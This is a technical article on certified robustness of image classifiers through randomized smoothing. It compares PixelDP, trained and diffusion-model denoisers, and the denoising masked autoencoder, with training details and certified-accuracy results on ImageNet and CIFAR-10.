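Small values of a and b mean that no permitted perturbation can change the output distribution much. The inequality also limits the average score that each label receives over many noise draws. Suppose the leading label has an average score of s₁ and its closest rival s₂. In the worst case a perturbation lowers the leader's average to (s₁ − b)/e^a and raises the rival's to e^a·s₂ + b. The leader stays ahead whenever

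s₁ > e^(2a)·s₂ + (1 + e^a)·b.

Lecuyer and colleagues built their networks with a = 1 and b = 0.05. If one other class has all of the remaining score, the top class needs an average score above about 0.90 to certify the full size L. For a perturbation half as large, a also halves, and an average of 0.77 is enough.

For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise inside the autoencoder, after the first convolution, though they could have added it directly to the image. The rest of the autoencoder learned to reconstruct the image from these noisy values. The proof requires the amount of noise to match the first layer's sensitivity, meaning the largest change in its output per unit of change in the image. Ordinary training would scale up the layer's outputs until the noise no longer mattered. To prevent this, they adjusted the layer after every training step to keep its sensitivity at or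 below 1.

The guarantee holds for everything computed after the noise is added. If two noisy signals have nearly the same distribution, any further computation on them gives results with nearly the same distribution, which the privacy literature calls the post-processing property. The remaining autoencoder layers and the whole classifier can therefore be of any size and design, as long as no connection lets the original image bypass the noise.

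Lecuyer and colleagues placed a small autoencoder in front of Inception v3, an already trained classifier. The autoencoder had three convolutional layers in its encoder and was much quicker to train than Inception. They then fine-tuned Inception for 20,000 steps on the autoencoder's outputs, keeping the autoencoder's weights fixed.

Inception's accuracy on clean images fell from 77.5% to 68.3% with noise set for L = 0.1, to 57.7% for L = 0.3 and to 37.7% for L = 1.0. The L = 0.1 network had a certified accuracy of 59% against ℓ2 perturbations smaller than 0.09, and the L = 0.3 network had 40% against perturbations up to 0.2. No earlier defence had certified anything on ImageNet, but these radii are small. An ℓ2 norm of 0.09 is equivalent to changing a single colour value by 23 of its 255 steps.

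Real attacks did much less damage than the certified worst case. Lecuyer and colleagues adapted a strong attack to their defence by averaging the gradients over 20 noise draws at each step. With perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.5, the attack reduced the accuracy of an unprotected Inception network to 11%, while the PixelDP network built for L = 0.1 stayed above 60%.

Part of this gap comes from the proof. Cohen and colleagues showed that PixelDP's guarantee is loose, so the network is always more robust than PixelDP certifies. For L = 0.1, the PixelDP formula gives σ = 0.25, and a leading score of 0.90 certifies a radius of 0.1. With the same noise and a vote share of 0.90, the tight theorem certifies a radius of about 0.33.

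### Denoisers for a fixed classifier

PixelDP still required training the classifier on the autoencoder's outputs, and Salman and colleagues saw its autoencoder mainly as a way to save training time. They wanted to leave the classifier untouched. Their method was meant for companies that sell image recognition online and would rather not maintain a second, robust model, and for those companies' customers, who can't retrain the model.

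With the classifier fixed, the certificate depends on how well the denoiser prepares images for it. Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, using standard convolutional designs. One training objective was the usual squared-error reconstruction loss. The other, which they call the stability loss, is

average of CE( F(D(x + η)), f(x) ), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

F gives the classifier's probabilities for the denoised image, and f(x) is the label the classifier assigns to the clean image. The cross-entropy CE is large when F gives that label a low probability. Training changes only the denoiser's parameters. The loss needs no human labels, and replacing f(x) with the true label made little difference.

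The stability loss resembles the one Liao and colleagues used for their guided denoiser, and it similarly left strange artefacts in the images. Denoisers trained with it still gave higher certified accuracy than denoisers with cleaner outputs. Guidance from the classifier didn't make Liao and colleagues' filter a successful defence, but here it only has to raise p.

Minimising the stability loss requires gradients from the classifier. These are easy to compute in the white-box setting, where the defender has the classifier's parameters. (Here "white-box" describes the defender's access, not the attacker's.) In the black-box setting, the defender can only submit images and see the outputs, so Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using other classifiers as stand-ins and then attached it to the one they wanted to protect.

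On ImageNet, training with the stability loss from the start took too much compute. The denoiser was instead trained on reconstruction for about nine hours on four GPUs, then fine-tuned with the stability loss for another 36 to 42 hours, depending on the classifier. The table gives certified accuracy for a ResNet-50.

| Base classifier | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
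| Ordinary ResNet-50, no denoiser | 32% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, with black-box denoiser | 48% | 31% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Same, with white-box denoiser | 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 62% | 52% | 45% | 39% | 29% |

At r = 0.5, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33% when trained with access to the classifier and to 31% when trained without it. A single stand-in classifier was enough, and a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 worked about equally well. Both are similar to the ResNet-50, so the experiment doesn't show how well a denoiser would transfer to a very different network.

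Access to the classifier mattered more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. At r = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the white-box denoiser reached 41% certified accuracy, close to the 45% of a classifier trained on noisy images. The black-box denoiser reached only 20%, even though Salman and colleagues used 14 stand-in classifiers to train it. On ImageNet, the white-box denoiser trailed the noise-trained classifier by 19 points at r = 0.5 and 25 points at r = 1.0.

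Salman and colleagues regarded the noise-trained classifier as the upper limit of their method, because training on noise can adapt the whole network to noisy images. They noted that they had simply picked two common denoisers and that a better one might improve the results.

Adding the denoiser raised certified accuracy on all four commercial services tested, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, even though the researchers didn't know what models the services ran. Each service classified 100 copies of each of 100 ImageNet photographs, with noise of σ = 0.25 added to every copy before denoising. This was far fewer copies than usual, to limit the cost. With 100 copies and the usual failure probability of 0.001, the certified radius can't exceed 0.375 even if every answer agrees.

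### A diffusion model as the denoiser

The better denoiser came from image generation, where diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths. Lee had tried one in denoised smoothing in 2021 and reached 41% certified accuracy on ImageNet at r = 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a newer and stronger diffusion model with 552 million parameters, without modifying it. They classified the denoised images with BEiT-large, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. BEiT was itself pre-trained by masked image modeling, in which the model learns to predict the content of hidden patches.

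The two methods describe noise differently, so the defender has to translate between them. Smoothing adds noise to the image and leaves the image itself at full strength. A diffusion model trains on mixtures in which the image fades as the noise grows,

x_t = √w_t · x + √(1 − w_t) · ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I),

where the weight w_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the timestep t increases. Multiplying the smoothed input x + η by √w_t gives the image the right strength, and its noise then has a standard deviation of σ√w_t. This has to equal √(1 − w_t), which gives

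σ² = (1 − w_t)/w_t, or w_t = 1/(1 + σ²).

The defender looks up the timestep with that weight, scales the noisy image and passes both to the diffusion model. Before calculating the weight, the defender doubles σ because the model expects pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1. Noise of σ = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale therefore counts as 1.0 in the formula, which gives a weight of 1/2.

A diffusion model generates a picture in hundreds of steps. At each step, it estimates the finished image, then blends this estimate with the current noisy image and some fresh noise to get a slightly less noisy version. Carlini and colleagues stopped after the first estimate and sent it to the classifier. This estimate is usually blurry but faithful to the original image. The full process gives a sharper picture, but the extra detail is often invented, and the result may show a different object.

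Their explanation is that the noisy input already contains all the information about the original that the model will get. Later steps can't add information, and the fresh noise destroys some of it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which used the same diffusion model on ImageNet, also reports that the randomness from additional denoising steps lowers accuracy on clean images. Using a single step also saves a lot of computation, since certification repeats the whole procedure for every noisy copy.

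The problem seems to be the fresh noise, not the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler that takes 18 steps without adding noise. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1.0, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 50.8% to 54.0%, and a Wide-ResNet's from 35.8% to 53.8%. But it needs 35 runs of the diffusion model for each noisy copy, and they used the one-step method for their certified results.

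Used this way, the diffusion model is a denoiser, much like those of Salman and colleagues. To find out why it worked better, Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. The table shows a vision transformer's uncertified accuracy on the denoised images.

| Noise levels used in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
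| Only the level used in the test | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Everything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

A denoiser trained only at the noise level it will be used on, as in Salman and colleagues' method, did worst in every column. Training at other noise levels as well improved the results, perhaps because the model learns fine detail from light noise and overall shapes from heavy noise. The same model can then also be used for every σ.

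The next table gives the certified accuracy of the ImageNet pipeline on 1,000 test images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The last two rows show two classifiers trained on noisy images, the ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues and DRT. For each classifier, the table uses the noise level that gives the best result at each radius. DRT trains several networks together and combines their predictions, and it had the best previous results at the larger radii.

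| Base classifier | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model and BEiT, σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion model and BEiT, σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion model and BEiT, σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Noise-trained ResNet-50 | 44–67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
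| DRT | 50–55% | 46.8% | 44.4% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

At r = 0.5, the pipeline reached a certified accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 57% for the best earlier method of any kind. Salman and colleagues' supposed upper limit therefore applied only to the denoisers and classifiers they had compared. The pipeline no longer led by r = 1.5, and at r = 3 its certified accuracy was 13.1%, 10 points below DRT's.

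Carlini and colleagues' improvement over the earlier denoisers has several causes. They changed both the denoiser and the classifier, and the new classifier, BEiT, had been trained on more data than ImageNet provides. Their CIFAR-10 experiments help to separate these causes. With a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, the diffusion model reached 55.7% certified accuracy at r = 0.5, compared with 41% for Salman and colleagues' white-box denoiser and ResNet-110. Replacing the Wide-ResNet with a vision transformer pre-trained on a larger dataset raised this to 63.0%, so about two thirds of the total gain came without the extra data.

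### Why certified accuracy falls at large radii

Some of the fall comes from the vote itself. Certifying r = 3, the largest radius, at σ = 1.0 requires a lower bound on p of at least Φ(3), or 0.99865. With 10,000 noisy copies, at most three may get a different label, so a denoiser that goes wrong once in a thousand attempts is too unreliable. Certifying r = 0.5 at σ = 0.25 allows about 180 such copies.

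The number of copies also makes the comparison with noise-trained classifiers uneven. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) notes that the published ImageNet figures for those classifiers were computed with 100,000 copies. At r = 3 this allows about 100 wrong votes, or 1 in 1,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 for the diffusion pipeline. Some of the 10-point deficit may come from this difference.

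Carlini and colleagues attribute this to hallucination. When noise has hidden most of the image, the diffusion model may fill in convincing features of another class, and the classifier then assigns that class. The classifier might still have labelled a blurred or damaged image correctly.

Jang and colleagues show ImageNet examples at σ = 1.0 in which denoising removed the original object. For training, they count a denoised image as hallucinated if the classifier gives it any label other than the original. This definition is convenient but too broad, because a classifier can also mislabel an image that still shows the original object. They recognise this problem and update the selection as the classifier adapts to denoised images.

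Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, distinguish two kinds of error. In the first, the votes are spread across classes because the noise has destroyed too much of the image. In the second, the denoiser repeatedly produces images of the same wrong class, for example one suggested by the background.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, offer an explanation that doesn't require the object to disappear. A diffusion model estimates the noise and subtracts it. If the true noise is ε and the estimate is ε̂, the one-step result is

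x̂ = x + √((1 − w_t)/w_t) · (ε − ε̂).

The factor in front is the noise level on the model's own scale, so the same error in the estimate does more damage to the denoised image when the noise level is higher. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the distance between clean and denoised images grew with σ, both in pixel values and on a measure of visual similarity. The classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on, even when a person could still recognise the object.

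If this is right, training the classifier on denoised images should help. Carlini and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, keeping the diffusion model fixed. Lecuyer and colleagues had similarly fine-tuned Inception with their autoencoder in front of it.

| Classifier behind the diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
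| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Wide-ResNet | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |

The vision transformer gained about three points at each radius, rising from 76.7% to 79.3% at r = 0.25. The Wide-ResNet gained six to ten points and slightly outperformed the fine-tuned transformer at the two larger radii, although it was trained only on CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and colleagues think the transformer had less to gain because it already handled denoised images better.

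Hedayatnia and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet with the same diffusion model and a smaller version of BEiT. Fine-tuning on denoised images raised certified accuracy from 62% to 68% at r = 0.5 and from 13% to 22% at r = 3. They certified only 100 images, so each percentage point represents one image, but accuracy improved at all six radii they tested.

These gains suggest that hallucination explains only part of the loss. Fine-tuning can't restore an object that the denoiser has replaced, but it can teach the classifier to recognise objects that survived in an unfamiliar form. Judging by the ImageNet figures, failure to recognise such objects accounts for a good part of the loss at r = 3.

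Fine-tuning on hallucinated images may have a drawback of its own, because each image keeps its original label. If the denoiser has turned a dog into a cat, the classifier learns to call that cat a dog. Jang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 by leaving such images out of the main classification loss. Certified accuracy rose at large radii (from 21.9% to 23.7% at r = 1.5) but fell at small ones (from 52.4% to 48.1% at r = 0). Later fixes to diffusion pipelines combine this kind of selection with adversarial training.

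### The cost of two networks

Smoothing is slow even with a single network. For PixelDP on CIFAR-10, Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed 300 draws to certify an image, which took 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single draw. When they only needed a label, 25 draws were enough and took about three times as long as a single draw.

A separate denoiser multiplies that computation, because each noisy copy has to pass through both networks. The diffusion model and BEiT-large together have 857 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a noise-trained ResNet-50. A smaller classifier helps only a little. When Jang and colleagues replaced BEiT-large with an 87-million-parameter vision transformer, the 552-million-parameter denoiser they kept made up 86% of the pipeline's parameters.

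Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100, a data-centre GPU, in batches of 32. Certifying one photograph with 10,000 noisy copies would take about four hours if that is the time for each copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for the whole batch. A ResNet-50 would need about 11 seconds for 10,000 copies at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported on older hardware. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, and the diffusion model and vision transformer together processed 825 copies a second, or 100,000 in about two minutes.

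Carlini and colleagues obtained their ImageNet results without training anything, and could change σ without preparing a new denoiser. But for a service that certifies or classifies many images, running the denoiser soon takes more computation than training would have. This is a reason to train a single network to handle the noise itself, as Wu and colleagues did with their denoising masked autoencoder.

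## How the denoising masked autoencoder is trained

Carlini and colleagues' pipeline denoises a photograph before classifying it. Wu and colleagues argue that producing a clean photograph may be unnecessary. With a perfect denoiser, the smoothed classifier could be as accurate as an ordinary classifier on clean images, but even an acceptable denoiser requires a huge number of parameters. Classification requires only an internal representation that identifies the object and hardly changes from one noisy copy to the next. Wu and colleagues believed that a single vision transformer had enough capacity to learn such a representation directly.

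Wu and colleagues presented the denoising masked autoencoder (DMAE) at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023 and released the code. An encoder first learns, without labels, to help rebuild photographs from noisy fragments. Fine-tuning then turns it into the base classifier for randomized smoothing.

The base classifier in randomized smoothing only receives noisy images, so adding noise to masked pre-training may be worthwhile even if it does little for accuracy on clean images. *Improving Generative Pre-Training* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that combining the two had brought only marginal gains in recognition tasks.

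### Pre-training

One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a random crop of a training photograph and resize it to 224×224 pixels. This is the clean image x.
2. Add Gaussian noise η with σ = 0.25 to every pixel value.
3. Cut the noisy image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and remove 147 of them (75%) at random.
4. Pass the 49 remaining noisy patches, with their positions, through the encoder.
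5. Give the decoder the 49 encoded patches and a mask token for each missing one. It outputs a complete image x̂.
6. Compare x̂ with the clean image x and adjust the encoder and decoder together to reduce the error.

When colour values are scaled to 0–1, noise with σ = 0.25 typically shifts each value by the equivalent of about 64 on the 0–255 scale. The encoder never receives the removed patches, so adding the noise after masking instead of before would give it the same input.

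The loss is the mean squared error over every patch:

average over all patches i of ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖₂².

DMAE's loss weights all patches equally, and a quarter of them are visible. The ordinary masked autoencoder leaves visible patches out of its loss because they are clean and the network could reproduce them largely by copying. In DMAE, a copied patch would still contain its noise, giving a squared error of about σ² = 0.0625 per pixel value. The loss on visible patches therefore trains the network to denoise, while the loss on missing patches trains it to predict the rest of the picture from noisy surroundings.

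The decoder has eight transformer blocks of width 512, meaning that each token is a vector of 512 numbers. Wu and colleagues kept it small so that the encoder would have to learn most of what the training task requires. They discard the decoder before classification and would lose anything that only the decoder had learned about noise.

A small decoder also saves computation, one of the reasons He and colleagues gave for the design. The decoder processes all 196 positions, while the encoder processes only 49, so even this small decoder accounts for about half of the multiplications in pre-training a ViT-Base, by a rough count.

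### Model sizes and training length

Wu and colleagues trained two encoders, a ViT-Base with 87 million parameters and a ViT-Large with 304 million. They describe the ViT-Large as having 16 blocks of width 1,024, which doesn't fit its parameter count. A block of width w has about 12w² parameters, which is 12.6 million at this width, so 16 blocks would have about 202 million. Twenty-four blocks would have about 302 million, and the input and output layers would bring the total to 304 million.

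The ordinary masked autoencoder's ViT-Large also has 24 blocks, according to its settings file on Hugging Face, *vit-mae-large / config.json*. Each block has a width of 1,024 and 16 attention heads, which perform their calculations in parallel. The weights file on Hugging Face's *vit_large_patch16_224.mae* page is 1.21 GB, or about 303 million parameters at four bytes each, which fits 24 blocks of that width. The 16 in Wu and colleagues' description may be a mix-up with the number of heads, and anyone rebuilding the model should use 24 blocks.

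They also give 16 heads for the ViT-Base, where the standard design has 12. The number of heads doesn't change the parameter count, so the same check can't show which figure is right.

Both encoders were trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images in batches of 4,096. The ViT-Base trained for 1,100 epochs (passes through the whole set), with roughly 344,000 updates, and the ViT-Large for 1,600 epochs, with roughly 500,000.

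Wu and colleagues pre-trained their encoders only at a noise level of σ = 0.25, although they later used them at higher levels. Pre-training at a range of levels might have worked better, as it did for Carlini and colleagues' diffusion models on CIFAR-10.

### Fine-tuning on noisy images

For classification, a single linear layer replaces the decoder and predicts the label from the encoder's output. The patches are no longer masked, so the encoder receives all 196, still with noise on them. The encoder and the new layer train together on labelled ImageNet photographs.

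Wu and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder separately with noise of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, producing three base classifiers per model size. The settings below are for ImageNet.

| Setting | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 |
| Epochs | 1,100 (Base), 1,600 (Large) | 100 (Base), 50 (Large) |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Base learning rate | 0.00015 | 0.0005 (Base), 0.001 (Large) |
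| Warm-up, then cosine decay | 40 epochs | 5 epochs |
| AdamW momentum | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.999 |
| Weight decay | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Layer-wise learning-rate decay | none | 0.65 (Base), 0.75 (Large) |
| Drop path | none | 0.1 (Base), 0.2 (Large) |
| Label smoothing | none | 0.1 |
| Augmentation besides noise | random resized crops | RandAug (9, 0.5), mixup 0.8, cutmix 1.0 |

AdamW is a standard training algorithm. Drop path, RandAug, mixup and cutmix are common ways to stop a vision transformer from memorising its training set. Drop path skips parts of the network at random during training. RandAug applies random distortions such as rotations and colour changes. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and cutmix pastes a piece of one image into another.

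Layer-wise decay gives each block a smaller learning rate than the block above it. The decay factor is 0.65 and the ViT-Base has 12 blocks, so the first block's learning rate is about 0.6% of the new classification layer's. Fine-tuning should therefore leave the early blocks close to their pre-trained state.

### The fine-tuning loss

To the usual cross-entropy on noisy images, Wu and colleagues add two terms from Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. The full loss for an image x with label y is

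average of CE( F(x + η), y ) + λ · average of KL( F̂(x) ‖ F(x + η) ) + μ · H( F̂(x) ).

F(x + η) is the network's list of class probabilities for one noisy copy of the image, and F̂(x) is the mean of these lists over many copies. Both averages run over the noise η, while the image stays fixed. The weights λ and μ set the strength of the added terms.

The cross-entropy CE is −log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Lowering it makes the network assign that label to more of the noisy copies. This raises p, the fraction of copies assigned the winning label, and so increases the certified radius.

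The middle term penalises disagreement between the copies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two lists of probabilities P and Q is the sum of P_k · log(P_k/Q_k) over the classes k. It is zero only when the lists are identical.

Jeong and Shin based this term on the certificate. A smoothed classifier can certify a radius of ε only if p is at least Φ(ε/σ). Training can't raise p directly, because p comes from counting votes and a count has no useful gradient. The network's probabilities do have gradients, so training instead pushes them to agree across noisy copies. If they are the same for every copy, every copy gets the same label and p is 1.

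A network that gives all 1,000 classes the same probability on every copy is perfectly consistent but useless. The last term discourages this by penalising H, the entropy of the mean prediction. H is the sum of −F̂_k · log F̂_k over the classes, and it is largest when all classes are equally likely. When Jeong and Shin left this term out in tests on MNIST, a large λ often drove the predictions close to uniform.

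Neither added term depends on the correct label, so the cross-entropy still has to make the vote favour the correct class. It fails to do this if λ is too large. At λ = 50, Jeong and Shin's training often produced a classifier with the largest possible radius for every image, even when its accuracy had fallen to chance.

### An example with two networks

Suppose two networks classify noisy copies of a dog photograph at σ = 0.5, and both give probability only to "dog" and "wolf". One, the erratic network, usually gives "dog" a very high probability but sometimes gives "wolf" a very high probability instead. The other, the steady network, gives "dog" a slightly higher probability than "wolf" every time. The table uses invented probabilities and Wu and colleagues' weights for this noise level, λ = 2 and μ = 0.5.

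| | Erratic network | Steady network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog" | 0.94 on 80% of copies, 0.10 on 20% | 0.60 on every copy |
| Share of votes for "dog" (p) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Certified radius | 0.42 | 1.60, the limit with 10,000 copies |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Consistency term, times 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Entropy term, times 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Total loss | 1.53 | 0.85 |

The steady network's certified radius is almost four times as large as the erratic network's. Each noisy copy counts as one vote regardless of the network's confidence, so the erratic network's 94% confidence does not increase its radius. The cross-entropy is the same for both networks, and only the consistency term distinguishes them.

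The entropy term slightly favours the erratic network, because its mean prediction is further from an even split. For the steady network, this term and the cross-entropy both push the probability of "dog" above 0.60. The extra margin is useful because at 0.60 a modest change in the prediction would be enough to change a vote.

On an MNIST test image, a smoothed classifier trained with Jeong and Shin's method behaved somewhat like the steady network, with lower but more consistent confidence than smoothed classifiers trained in other ways.

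### Cost and settings of the consistency terms

The consistency term needs at least two noisy copies of each image, because with only one, the mean prediction is the same as that copy's prediction and the divergence is zero. Jeong and Shin found that two copies worked almost as well as four or eight. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier took 8.7 hours with two copies, compared with 4.6 hours for plain noise augmentation and 23.1 hours for adversarial training of the smoothed classifier. Wu and colleagues also estimate the averages by sampling, but don't say how many copies they used.

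For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the added terms raised certified accuracy at r = 1.0 from 37% to 44%. Accuracy at r = 0 fell from 57% to 55%.

Stability training, an older method with a similar penalty, did not do as well. It trains the network to label clean images correctly and to give similar predictions on noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, it achieved no better average certified radius than plain noise augmentation at any of the three noise levels. Jeong and Shin attribute this to training the network to do well on both clean and noisy images. Smoothing only requires it to do well on noisy images, and their own loss uses no clean ones.

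An earlier version of Jeong and Shin's paper gave the consistency and entropy terms the same weight, so they added up to a single cross-entropy between each prediction and the mean. The final version weights them separately. Wu and colleagues set λ to 2 throughout, and set μ to 0.5 for σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, and to 0.1 for σ = 1.0. Their table of settings lists μ as η, the symbol they use for the noise everywhere else. Jeong and Shin also lowered μ to 0.1 for ImageNet at σ = 1.0. Heavy noise can hide the object, and strongly encouraging confident predictions may then do more harm than good.

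### Transfer to CIFAR-10

Wu and colleagues also adapted the ViT-Base to CIFAR-10. They enlarged its 32×32-pixel images to 224×224 to fit the pre-trained encoder, so each 16×16 patch covers little more than two original pixels in each direction.

Because enlarged CIFAR-10 images look quite different from ImageNet photographs, Wu and colleagues continued the pre-training on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs before fine-tuning. They used a batch size of 512 and a base learning rate of 0.00005, a third of the original. This extra pre-training needs a decoder but no labels, so it makes sense to save the decoder's weights after the first round.

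Fine-tuning then took another 50 epochs with a batch size of 256. Horizontal flips replaced the heavier augmentation used for ImageNet, and most other settings stayed the same. A model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned without the continued pre-training had lower certified accuracy at all four radii they report.

The paper doesn't specify whether the noise is added before or after the image is enlarged, and the order matters for anyone repeating the experiment. Enlarging an image by copying each pixel into a 7×7 block multiplies the ℓ2 norm of any perturbation by seven. If the noise is added afterwards, a radius certified on the enlarged image shrinks to a seventh on the original. The noise has to be added to the 32×32 image for the results to be comparable with other CIFAR-10 certificates.

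Wu and colleagues probably added the noise before enlarging the images, because their models' accuracy falls steeply as σ rises. If they had added independent noise to the enlarged pixels, the network could have removed most of it by averaging neighbouring pixels, and accuracy would have fallen much more gradually.

### Training for several noise levels

Each model size is pre-trained once, at σ = 0.25, and the same encoder is then used for every noise level and both datasets. Fine-tuning has to be repeated for each combination of dataset and noise level, which isn't necessary with Carlini and colleagues' diffusion model.

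Fine-tuning is repeated for each noise level and takes substantial compute. It runs for far fewer epochs than pre-training, but the encoder processes all 196 patches instead of 49, and does so for every noisy copy of an image. By a rough count of multiplications, with two copies per image, fine-tuning a ViT-Base for one noise level takes about a third as much compute as pre-training it. Fine-tuning for all three levels takes about as much as pre-training. For the ViT-Large, which is pre-trained for longer and fine-tuned for fewer epochs, all three levels take a little over half as much compute as pre-training.

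In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a single CIFAR-10 model with σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.75. They then certified it on 1,000 images at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, and its certified accuracy was within about a percentage point of that of the models trained for each level. A model fine-tuned only at σ = 0.25 had an accuracy at σ = 0.5 and r = 0 that was 30 percentage points below that of the model trained for σ = 0.5. Varying the noise during fine-tuning could therefore replace at least two separate runs on CIFAR-10, but Wu and colleagues did not try it on ImageNet or at σ = 1.0.

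## Certified accuracy of the denoising masked autoencoder

Wu and colleagues certified DMAE on 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to choose the label and another 10,000 to certify it, with a failure probability of 0.001. Carlini and colleagues had used the same numbers of images and copies for their pipeline, which combines a diffusion model with BEiT. The table gives certified accuracy.

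| Base classifier | Parameters | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMAE ViT-Large | 304 million | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| DMAE ViT-Base | 87 million | 69.6% | 57.9% | 47.8% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 857 million | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Best earlier noise-trained classifier | varies | 57.0% | 45.0% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

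The last row takes the highest published figure at each radius, so it mixes several methods. DMAE's ViT-Large has the best result in every column. Its lead over the diffusion pipeline grows from 2.5 points at r = 0.5 to 15.6 at r = 1.5. The ViT-Base has a tenth of the pipeline's parameters. It trails the pipeline slightly at r = 0.5 but leads from r = 1.0 onwards.

Wu and colleagues' tables leave out DRT, the ensemble behind the last three figures in the bottom row, so the ViT-Base ranks second in them at r = 3.0, although DRT's 23.4% is slightly higher. Jang and colleagues note that DRT had the advantage of 100,000 noisy copies per image. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) certified one of their own models with both numbers of copies. The larger number added 0.2 to 1.0 points at radii up to 2.5. A similar gain would put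 the ViT-Base level with DRT at r = 3.0.

### Three classifiers in one row

The top row takes the best of three noise levels at each radius, so no single model achieves all of its figures. The next table lists the results for each DMAE classifier separately.

| Model and noise level | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large, σ = 0.25 | 81.7% | 73.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
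| ViT-Large, σ = 0.5 | 77.6% | 72.4% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT-Large, σ = 1.0 | 65.7% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 47.9% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| ViT-Base, σ = 0.25 | 78.1% | 69.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT-Base, σ = 0.5 | 73.0% | 64.8% | 57.9% | 47.8% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT-Base, σ = 1.0 | 58.0% | 53.3% | 47.1% | 41.7% | 35.4% | 22.5% |

A defender has to choose one of these rows in advance, without knowing how large the perturbations will be. Choosing a noise level separately for each image would not solve this problem, because the smoothing theorem assumes a fixed σ and an attacker might influence the choice.

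For the ViT-Large, accuracy on unperturbed images (r = 0) falls from 81.7% to 65.7% as σ rises, so certifying images at r = 3.0 means losing 16 points of ordinary accuracy. The masked autoencoder of He and colleagues, at the same size, reached 84.9% without any smoothing, so the loss at σ = 0.25 is fairly small by comparison. The middle setting looks like a good compromise, because it is only 1.2 points behind the σ = 0.25 model at r = 0.5 and certifies more than half of the images at r = 1.5.

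At σ = 0.5, the diffusion pipeline labels 77.1% of unperturbed images correctly, almost the same as DMAE's ViT-Large. But the ViT-Large certifies 69% of its correctly labelled images at r = 1.5, compared with 49% for the pipeline. DMAE's advantage is that its votes are more consistent from one noisy copy to the next.

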